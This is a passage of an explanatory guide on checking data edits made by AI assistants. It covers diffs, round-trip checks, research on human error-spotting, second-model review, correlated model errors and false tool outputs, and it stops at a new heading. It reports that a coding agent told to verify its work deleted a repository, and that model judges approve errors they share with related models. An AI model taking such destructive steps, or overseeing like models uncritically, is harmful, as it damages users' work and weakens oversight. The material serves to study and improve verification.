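Some edits can be reversed exactly. If the assistant splits a customer file by region, a script can rejoin the parts and compare the result with the original. The repeated-editing benchmark used this method to score models without an answer key. The method is useful when the returned data look so different from the original that comparing them directly is awkward.

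The reverse step should be a fixed script, preferably one the user has written. If the assistant reverses its own work in the same session, it may still have the original values in its context and copy them back. Some edits can't be undone. If the assistant has rounded 41,250 to 41 thousand, no script can recover the 250, so the round trip is expected to fail.

A round trip can also miss a misreading if the reverse step repeats it. If the assistant wrongly takes the 03 in 03/04/2026 for the month, and the reverse step does the same, the original entry comes back exactly. The match shows that no information was lost, but not that the assistant read the date correctly.

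### When nearly every cell differs

A full diff is easy to read when few cells should change. If the user asked for every date to be reformatted, the diff lists almost 20,000 differences, and a handful of wrong ones can easily go unnoticed. The user therefore needs to separate the requested changes from the rest.

One way is to write down the expected change as a rule, apply it to a copy of the original, and compare the result with the returned file. The exceptions are then

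all cells where returned value ≠ rule(original value),

plus any missing or extra rows. For the customer file, the rule would turn day/month/year into year-month-day and leave every other column alone. The diff might then break down like this:

| Type of difference | Number | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Dates that changed according to the rule | 19,700 | Looks at a few |
| Dates that changed in some other way | 288 | Looks for a common cause |
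| Missing rows | 12 | Restores them or asks why they are gone |
| Changed comments | 3 | Restores the original text |

The user now has 303 differences to deal with instead of about 20,000, and many of them may have the same cause. Suppose all 288 odd dates come from a branch that writes the month first, and the assistant correctly changed entries such as 04/13/2026 to 2026-04-13. The exceptions would then show that the rule is wrong.

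They also suggest that the comparison missed other errors. If the assistant read the same branch's 03/04/2026 as 3 April instead of 4 March, the result matches the user's rule, so it doesn't appear among the exceptions. In a year of 365 days, 221 have a day number above 12, so swapping day and month gives an impossible date. Another 132 become a different valid date, and the remaining 12, such as 5 May, stay the same. If sign-ups are spread evenly over the year, 288 impossible dates suggest about 170 more (288 × 132/221) that are valid but wrong.

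Other requests need different rules:

| Request | Expected change | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove exact duplicates | Every deleted row has an identical row that remains | Deleted rows without a match |
| Fill in missing incomes | Only blank cells change | Incomes that already had a value |
| Tidy company names | Only capitals, spaces and punctuation change | Names with different letters or digits |
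| Turn 12 monthly columns into rows | Each customer has 12 rows with the same amounts as before | Missing, extra or altered amounts |

The last request reshapes the whole table. The original has one row per customer, so the customer number alone identifies a row. The new table should have 240,000 rows, each identified by customer number and month together. Some reshaping functions drop blank cells, so a result with 231,500 rows may mean that 8,500 blanks have been lost. Whether that matters depends on whether a blank meant "no sale" or "not recorded".

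These rules don't need to predict every new value. The rule for missing incomes ensures that the assistant has not overwritten an income that a customer stated. It doesn't test whether the filled-in amounts are reasonable, which the user can consider separately.

There may be no useful rule for corrections to spelling or wording, but it helps to group identical replacements and sort them by frequency. If an assistant has changed 3,000 company names, the diff may contain only 140 different replacements, such as "Ltd" becoming "Limited" 2,100 times. Few people would read 3,000 changes carefully, but they could read 140. One wrong replacement near the top of the list can damage hundreds of rows. Replacements that occur only once, such as "Smyth Foods" becoming "Smith Foods", are the most likely to depend on a guess about a particular company.

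The user should write the rule, or at least decide what it will be, before seeing the result. If the assistant writes the rule afterwards, the rule may contain the same misunderstanding as the result, and the check will then miss the error.

### How well fixed checks work in a benchmark

There is little direct evidence of how many errors checks like these find in ordinary data work. In *DOCOPS*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested similar checks on office files. The DocOps benchmark has 210 tasks with spreadsheets, text documents, presentations and PDFs. Each task has its own verifier, a fixed program that checks whether the finished file contains the requested changes, has a sound underlying structure, and preserves the parts that had to stay the same.

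To test the verifiers, the researchers took 36 correct results and damaged each in five ways:

| Planted violation | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong content in the requested change | 35 of 36 |
| Damaged structure, such as a broken table | 33 of 36 |
| Change to something that had to stay the same | 34 of 36 |
| Missing file | 36 of 36 |
| Unreadable file | 36 of 36 |
| Total | 174 of 180 (97%) |

The verifiers found 102 of 108 violations (94%), excluding missing and unreadable files, which any user would notice. One of the six they missed affected only how a worksheet was displayed.

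In a second test, a person examined 128 of the verifiers' decisions on files produced by AI agents and agreed with 122 of them. The verifiers had wrongly accepted three files and wrongly rejected three. In one wrongly accepted file, the agent had put the slides in the right order but also changed the size of the presentation, which the verifier did not check. One wrongly rejected file represented a page break in a way the verifier did not allow for.

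A user shouldn't expect to find 94% of errors, because a benchmark verifier contains information the user lacks. Jiang and colleagues created the source files and the instructions, so they knew what a correct result looked like. One spreadsheet verifier, for instance, requires a formula that produces 9,125 for maintenance and 3,385 for operations. A user who asks an assistant to add up costs generally doesn't know the totals in advance. The researchers also kept the files small and wrote down in advance what had to stay the same, which users often leave unclear in real requests.

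The original file is an equally good reference for the parts that must not change. A full diff of those parts can even be stricter than a benchmark verifier, which checks only the items its designers listed. The user can check the requested changes only as far as the rule specifies the correct result. If the request was to reformat dates, the rule covers nearly everything. If it was to find the most profitable customers, a comparison can confirm that the assistant left the sales records intact, but not that it calculated profit the way the user meant.

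## Review by people

Judging whether a result answers the right question requires a person who knows what the result is for. People also do much simpler checks by eye, such as comparing two columns of numbers, and they are surprisingly bad at them.

### Checking by eye and entering data twice

Researchers have tested simple ways to check data that people type into a computer from paper questionnaires. In visual checking, the typist compares the screen with the paper. In double entry, someone types everything twice and the computer lists where the two versions differ.

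In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to double entry, visual checking or typing the data once without a check. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how well the answers to a questionnaire's questions agree with each other. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

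Visual checking also did badly on data that was already in the computer. *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (Hensley, Grob and Barchard, 2011) reports that visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data.

Double entry can still fail. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and had 412 students look for them. Double entry was again the most accurate method, though slow. Students who made mistakes with it had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper original, sometimes adding a new error.

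In everyday clinical research, the advantage of double entry looks much smaller. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

| How the data got into the database | Error rate | Wrong values per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person extracted them from medical records | 6.57% | 6,570 |
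| A scanner read them from forms | 0.74% | 740 |
| One person typed them once | 0.29% | 290 |
| Two people typed them independently | 0.14% | 140 |

Double entry only halves the error rate in the pooled papers. But most of these papers reported an error rate without comparing methods, and some single-entry projects also used software that flagged unlikely values. The randomized experiments are better evidence that double entry itself reduces errors, although the size of the benefit in professional work is uncertain.

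The error rate was highest for medical records, where a person has to find the right passage and decide what it means. An assistant does similar work when it turns a folder of letters or invoices into a table. The human error rate doesn't apply to the assistant, but such a table probably needs more checking than a file the assistant only reformatted.

If the original is a data file, a diff compares the values better than a user can by eye. If the source is on paper or in a scan, the user can type a sample of its values without looking at the assistant's version, then have the computer list the mismatches. The user should check each mismatch against the source to avoid the students' mistake of making the two versions agree.

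### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Someone who reads through a returned file sees mostly correct values and a few errors. Psychologists study a similar task, in which people look at many pictures, such as X-rays of luggage, and say whether each one contains a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of targets people miss can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets become rare.

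To find out why, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets were rare, sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a large shift. People could still recognise a target, but they were quicker to decide that nothing was there. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true shift is probably smaller.

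Inattention also contributes to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. The two explanations may overlap, since someone who isn't paying attention will mostly answer that no target is there.

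Experience gives little protection against the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

The people in these experiments searched pictures, not tables, so the size of the effect in data work is unknown. Most of the experiments put rare targets in 2% to 5% of the pictures, whereas the damaged gene lists had about one altered name in 800. On the other hand, the criterion shifted more when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, and someone reviewing a file rarely gets that feedback. Still, the 60% detection rate from spreadsheet inspections is probably too high for a long file with few errors.

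Trying harder doesn't seem to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried, including slower answers and a second searcher. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

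Users can make errors more common in what they read by having a program pick out suspicious rows first. In the earlier example of a list with 30 wrong rows in 20,000, this raised the share of wrong rows from 0.15% to about 12%. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* reports a real case from a research project with paper questionnaires:

| Field | Real mistakes among records picked by a filter | Real mistakes among records picked at random |
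|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 of 416 | 1 of 800 |
| Number of children | 12 of 223 | 9 of 800 |
| Age at marriage | 15 of 424 | 5 of 336 |

The filter for age at marriage produced many false alarms, and its advantage was not statistically significant.

Looking for something specific also helps. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for particular items and, at the same time, for anything in a broad category. When both kinds of target were equally common, they missed 9% of the particular items and 23% of the category targets. When the category targets were rarer, they missed 5% and 37.5%. In a data review, "a postcode with four digits" is a particular target, while "anything odd" is a very broad category.

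### How much people find in AI output

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched data analysts check AI analyses in an early study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* The analysts often made quick sanity checks on the data. To tell whether the AI had grouped the data correctly, they had to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts, and experience in data analysis was often essential.

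Later studies checked people's findings against known errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a test fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. People readily noticed a problem when a test failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

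Many of them had checked the code, but with generic checks that could not reveal the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. Scrolling to the end of a data file to see whether it looks complete is a generic check. Looking up a customer whose postcode begins with a zero is more useful, because the result will be different if the software has dropped the zeros.

Reviewers can find very few errors even when they search hard. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a research paper based on an AI agent's work, so that the paper misreported the agent's results. Four reviewers had one hour with the paper and the code. They reported 21 problems between them, but only one matched a planted error. Another four reviewers also had an AI system that could search the agent's full records, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

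Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many errors, but that ratio depends on the single error that the reviewers without AI help found. The other 20 problems those reviewers reported may also have been real, since an AI-written paper can contain errors that nobody planted. The result is still a reason not to assume that someone could find the errors in code just because the code is available.

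Experts did better on a more familiar task, reviewing the ratings that *EduPanel*, a system of three AI agents, gave to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings (*EduPanel*, 2026). They caught 51% of the cases in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it overlooked something.

The experts also had their own ratings, which they rarely changed after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Having their own answer seems to protect people somewhat against a wrong one, but it also means they may ignore good advice.

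Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students independently checked the same 198 AI outputs, which listed the topics, sources and methods in passages from financial reports. One student found fault with 41 outputs and the other with 16. Both accepted 145, so they both found fault with only four. If each had picked the same number of outputs at random, they would have had about three in common. Either the students noticed mostly different errors, or many of their objections were matters of opinion. In either case, one reviewer's approval would have been weak evidence that an output was correct.

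### Explanations that sound reasonable

People who can't read code usually judge an analysis by the assistant's description of it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals accurate descriptions of eight flawed analyses of TV sales. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. The participants still missed many serious flaws, and no flaw was noticed by all ten.

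Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. One task was to calculate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Most participants failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. Participants were generally better at spotting errors in the description than omissions from it.

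In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the descriptions into clear steps. Eight of nine people then noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When the description also listed alternative methods for each step, four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help with some other tasks, perhaps because they encouraged people to think. The groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance, but clear steps are easy to ask for.

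A description of the work can also make people too trusting. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that searches the web. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had been reasonable. In one case, a participant read in the agent's log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

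The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it. Their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people with the ordinary display.

### Taking part in the work or reviewing it afterwards

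A reviewer who sees only the finished file has to work out what the assistant did. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that people should instead take part while the agent works. They built PISTA, an agent for Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation and the formula, can ask questions, and can change that step without starting again.

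Sixteen people used PISTA for one task and an ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent worked the same way but delivered a finished sheet with a summary. Each task had five parts, such as looking up prices or removing duplicates.

| Average per session | PISTA | Finished sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in the user's explanation of the work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

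Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight depends on users taking part in decisions, not on better ways of reviewing the result. Their data support only part of this conclusion. People explained the work better after using PISTA, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from users repeating PISTA's own explanations, but knowing which formula the agent used is valuable either way.

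The evidence that they caught more errors is weak. They found about one extra issue in every three sessions, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. The count of issues also includes those the software pointed out. Nobody counted the total number of errors, so the study gives no detection rate.

Task success was practically the same, and nearly half of the requirements remained unmet with either agent. Yet people trusted PISTA more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. If watching the agent work leads users to check less, that could cancel any benefit of watching.

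The study also didn't compare PISTA with a good review afterwards. People with the ordinary agent got a summary, but no diff and no list of the formulas it had used. To test the claim, researchers would have to show people the same explanations and formulas after the work was finished. A larger study might also find a difference in success that couldn't be detected with 16 people.

Pausing therefore makes most sense before a decision that affects every later step, such as which orders count as completed. The comparison at the end is still needed. When a single formula fills 500 cells, PISTA shows the user that formula instead of 500 highlighted cells, which would help just as much in a later review.

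### A procedure for reading the result

These findings suggest an order for reading, although no study tested the whole order. Suppose a user asked for a list of the company's most profitable customers, and the automatic checks showed that the sales records are intact.

| Step | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down what to expect before opening the result | Two known customers should be in the top ten |
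| 2 | Reads the choices that define the result | Whether profit takes account of returns and delivery costs |
| 3 | Reads the rows that a program has flagged | Customers with negative costs |
| 4 | Reads each formula or rule once | Profit = sales − costs |
| 5 | Recalculates a few cases from the source | An ordinary customer, one with a refund and one with a missing cost |
| 6 | Reads the assistant's summary | Whether it agrees with the user's notes |

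The user should make predictions before reading the assistant's answer, because a reasonable-looking answer can change what they expect. Each prediction should be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "total profit should be close to last year's 1.2 million" rather than "the figures should look sensible." The user should also list what a complete answer has to include, since people are bad at noticing what is missing. A failed prediction shows the user where to check, although it doesn't prove that the assistant made a mistake.

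The reviewer checks definitions before individual values because one wrong definition can affect every row. If the assistant has left out returns, for example, there is no point in checking the arithmetic customer by customer. The reviewer reads the summary last so that it doesn't sway them before they have looked at the evidence.

None of these studies establishes how many rows a person can read reliably in one sitting. A cautious rule is to read perhaps 50 flagged rows at a time, look for one specific problem in each pass, and stop when attention drifts. On the first pass, the reader should mark anything doubtful and decide later whether it is wrong. This is meant to counter readers' tendency to demand too much evidence when errors are rare, but it produces some extra false alarms. If there are thousands of flags, it is better to group them by cause than to read them all.

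Steps 3 and 5 require care but often little expertise. Step 2 usually needs someone who knows the field, and that knowledge becomes more important as assistants improve. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) analyses why 20 AI agents built faulty financial spreadsheets. For the 12 strongest, 85% of the faulty attempts came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the sheet. For the other eight, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors but no fewer errors of judgement.

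A sheet with such an error can look correct to an outsider. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of an insurance calculation that always divides the annual premium by 365, although the industry's convention requires the actual number of days in the year. If a customer cancels a $1,200 policy halfway through a leap year, the refund should be $600, but the formula gives $601.64. Nothing in the sheet reveals the mistake to a reader who doesn't know the convention. The same applies to tax rules, medical codes and a company's own definition of an active customer.

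Domain knowledge helps only if the expert applies it. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study surely knew that holidays affect sales, but most didn't think of it while reading a technical description. It may work better to ask the expert a plain question before showing them the analysis, such as "What usually causes a sudden peak in sales?" The user can then check whether the analysis covers each cause the expert names.

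## Checking by a second model or a repeated analysis

Careful review takes up an expert's time, so many users ask an AI model to check the work instead. Suppose an assistant has calculated last year's revenue from completed orders. There are four common ways to check its answer:

| Arrangement | What the checker works from | What it may share with the original analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its work | The request, its own steps and its answer | Its habits, its reading of the request and any false result it received |
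| Another model reviews the output | The request and the answer, perhaps with the code | Habits from similar training, and a reading suggested by the answer |
| Another model redoes the analysis without seeing the answer | The request and the untouched source | Habits from similar training, and any ambiguity in the request |
| A person or a conventional program recalculates the key figure | The source and a definition of the figure | Errors in the source or the definition |

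A second model or a repeated analysis is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the original analysis. If the assistant counted cancelled orders because it misread the status column, a checker that misreads the column in the same way will approve the wrong total.

### How correlation affects missed errors

Suppose two checkers look for the same errors, and they miss a share m₁ and m₂ of them. If they miss errors independently, the share that both miss is m₁ × m₂. If their misses are correlated, the formula needs another term, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

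share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. The share of errors missed by both cannot exceed the smaller of m₁ and m₂.

For example, suppose a file contains 1,000 errors. Checker A misses 10% of them and checker B misses 5%:

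| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of B's misses that A catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | About 25 | About 51% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 50 | 0% |

The checkers are equally accurate in all three rows, but the number of errors both miss differs by a factor of ten.

The formula leaves out an advantage of redoing an analysis, which is that a second answer can reveal an error even if it is also wrong. If one model calculates revenue of $1.9 million and another gets $2.3 million, the user knows there is a problem. The check fails only if both models produce the same wrong figure. A reviewer that only approves or rejects an answer gives no such warning when its verdict is wrong.

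### Programs written independently

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

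Each of the 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and 23 of them were then right on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Several students, for example, checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment at another institute revealed ambiguities in it. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered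 them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models in five coding systems to write programs in three languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

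Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting did not remove the shared mistake. About a third of the groups still failed, and those groups averaged 416 failures, close to the worst group's 419.

Using different models helps more than running one model repeatedly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Groups of five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was below 30% when all the solutions in a group came from the same model.

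### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors, but so were accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them.

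This affects models that grade other models, which tend to accept a wrong answer if they would have given the same one, and to reject a right answer that they would have got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

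The models in both studies are old, but newer work points the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent judges would have been expected to do this on less than one item. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

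A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

A common precaution is to choose a reviewing model from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested a version of this with 15 models, using each model's internal activity to read its verdicts on whether simple claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing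 an accurate reviewer therefore matters at least as much as choosing one from another company.

The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The user asks each reviewer about two opposite statements separately, such as "Store A earned more than Store B" and "Store A earned less than Store B". If the two stores' revenues differ, exactly one statement is true, so a reviewer that accepts both is wrong about one. Two reviewers that each accept both statements share an error. The method misses a reviewer that consistently reverses the comparison.

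### When a tool returns a false result

Two models can also share an error when they rely on the same faulty tool. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested how data agents handle faulty tool output. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, runs a tool normally, then changes its output before the agent sees it. In one task, Store B has the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the altered output gives that amount for Store A. The source table remains correct, so the agent can find the error by checking the rows.

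Researchers ran a GPT model in three agent systems on 118 tasks. The agents succeeded in 92% to 99% of tasks when their tools were accurate, and in 59% to 67% when given a false result.

How often agents checked depended on the error. Across several models, they looked at fresh evidence in only about a fifth of the runs in which the tool returned a wrong total or attached a figure to the wrong name, but in two thirds of the runs with outdated column descriptions. Runs with a check usually ended in the right answer. For wrong totals, agents checked in 21% of runs, and in 22% they reached the right answer after either checking or pointing out a discrepancy. For misleading search results, the corresponding figures were 44% and only 35%.

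These figures alone don't show that checking corrected the answer. The tool was wrong only once in these runs, so an agent that simply started again would get accurate data. To separate checking from a lucky retry, Tao and Yin compared four procedures using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Procedure | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 89% | 17 seconds |
| A new run that doesn't see the first answer and isn't told to check | 100% | 36 seconds |
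| A new run that receives the first answer and is told to check it | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist in both runs | 97% | 40 seconds |

A plain retry did at least as well as explicit checking, so the instruction to check can't account for all of the improvement. Seeing the earlier answer may also have misled the checker, but the evidence for this is weak because the automatic scorer seems to have underrated the checking run. On 20 tasks that people also scored, the automatic scorer gave the checking run 80%, while people gave both it and the plain retry 100%.

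In another test, the researchers controlled which data the agent received the second time. When the data were accurate, the agent was right in all 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews. When the data were false again, it was wrong every time with both methods. The accuracy of the data therefore mattered far more than whether the agent retried or reviewed.

Tools can also return false data repeatedly. Of 1,572 runs where this could happen, the agent checked but still gave the false answer in 101. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned false data. These rates may not apply to ordinary work, because the tables in ToxicBench are tiny, with at most 12 rows in the numerical tasks, and the researchers planted the errors.

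A repeated analysis should start from the untouched source and, if possible, use different software. Even two very different models will lose Namibia's country code if they both load the file with pandas' default settings.

### A separate critic for coding agents

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways to organise checking, using seven coding models. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, and SWE-bench Verified, where they fix faults in real software. When left to themselves, the agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited something.

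| Type of checking | Change on Terminal-Bench | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The agent has to check again before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate critic reviews the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The figures are percentage points of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models. The critic was another model in a new session. It could run its own tests but not change the work, and it sent its findings back to the agent. Using the critic raised the total cost by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by no more than 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Refusing to let the agent finish raised the total cost by 48% to 76%.

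This is good evidence that a separate critic can be worth using, because the final work was graded by automatic tests, not by the critic. But the critic was a different model from the agent and also worked in a new session, and the study can't show which difference mattered more. Hiding the agent's claims from the critic had no consistent benefit. The tasks also involved code, where a critic can often find a mistake by running the program and seeing it fail, but a wrong definition of revenue doesn't make a program fail.

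Checking can also do damage. One agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test, lost a required file and failed the task. The same model passed without those instructions. A data reviewer should therefore work on a copy or have read-only access.

### A model as a judge of two files

Asking a model to compare the original and edited files may be a poor substitute for checking them with a specialised program. In the test of repeated edits by Laban and colleagues, general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variance in the specialised programs' scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

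Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers weighted different kinds of damage. Even so, a score this loosely related to the actual changes is a poor substitute for a diff. A model is more useful after the diff, when it can sort the known differences by likely cause.

### Repeating a published analysis

Models can also redo whole studies. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, gave an agent 20 published papers based on an American cancer registry, together with the data. The agent wrote its own code and tried to reproduce 2,190 claims, such as an average age at diagnosis. It reproduced 77.4% of them, where a number counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published value.

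The agent could read the published results, so this wasn't a blind repetition. It may have tried different settings until its numbers matched, which would make the agreement less informative. The 420 failures are useful in another way, because Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of each:

| Cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Errors by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
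| The paper didn't fully specify the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| The original software was unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Suspected errors in the grading | 20 | 4.8% |
| Unknown | 26 | 6.2% |

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the original was wrong. In an office, the first check would be whether both analyses used the same version of the file.

The researchers then had AI look for hidden assumptions. For each paper, the system listed up to 20 choices behind the results, such as which patients to include, and proposed reasonable alternatives. It then reran the analysis, changing one choice at a time. It flagged a possible major effect on the conclusions for 55 (9.5%) of the 579 findings it had fully reproduced. Experts reviewed ten of these cases. In nine, they found the system had not shown that a reasonable alternative would change the conclusion. The tenth needed more work.

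Ten cases are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, but the result suggests that many of the warnings were wrong. Listing the choices can still be useful. For the revenue figure, a model might point out that the assistant dated orders by payment instead of delivery, then calculate the total both ways. The choice hardly matters if the totals are $2.30 million and $2.31 million, but if they are $2.3 million and $1.9 million, the user has to decide which definition is right.

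### The case for and against AI review

The best argument for AI review is that it finds errors people would miss, at little cost. The coding study and the earlier experiment both support this. In the experiment, reviewers with an AI system found far more planted errors than those without one. A model also doesn't get bored when errors are rare.

A model may not read every row. The software that runs it often shows it only a sample of the table, and Laban and colleagues found that models did more damage when they edited longer files. None of these studies measured how well a model finds rare errors in a list of 20,000 rows. A user who wants every row checked should ask for a script that checks them all, then run it.

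The main argument against AI review is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Strong evidence for this comes from multiple-choice questions, judging and programming. The pattern probably holds for data cleaning too, since several models replaced the film directors listed in a table with the same familiar names. A reviewing model with the same tendency would approve those changes, so two models can agree because both have made the same mistake.

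If two models disagree on the same question, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is more informative than agreement. The user can ask the reviewing model to support each objection with a row number or a calculation, then check it against the source. This takes less work than judging the model's overall assessment and makes false alarms easier to dismiss.

The user can recalculate the most important figure without a model, which avoids errors that the models might share. To check the revenue total, they could filter the original orders by status and add up the amounts with an ordinary formula. This takes a few minutes and checks only one number. The user should take the definition of revenue from the company's own rules, because copying the assistant's filter would also copy any mistake in it.

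## Combining the checks and estimating what still gets through

Every check misses some kinds of change, so users need to combine several and estimate what still gets through. A made-up example shows how the checks work together.

### A patient table with eight planted changes

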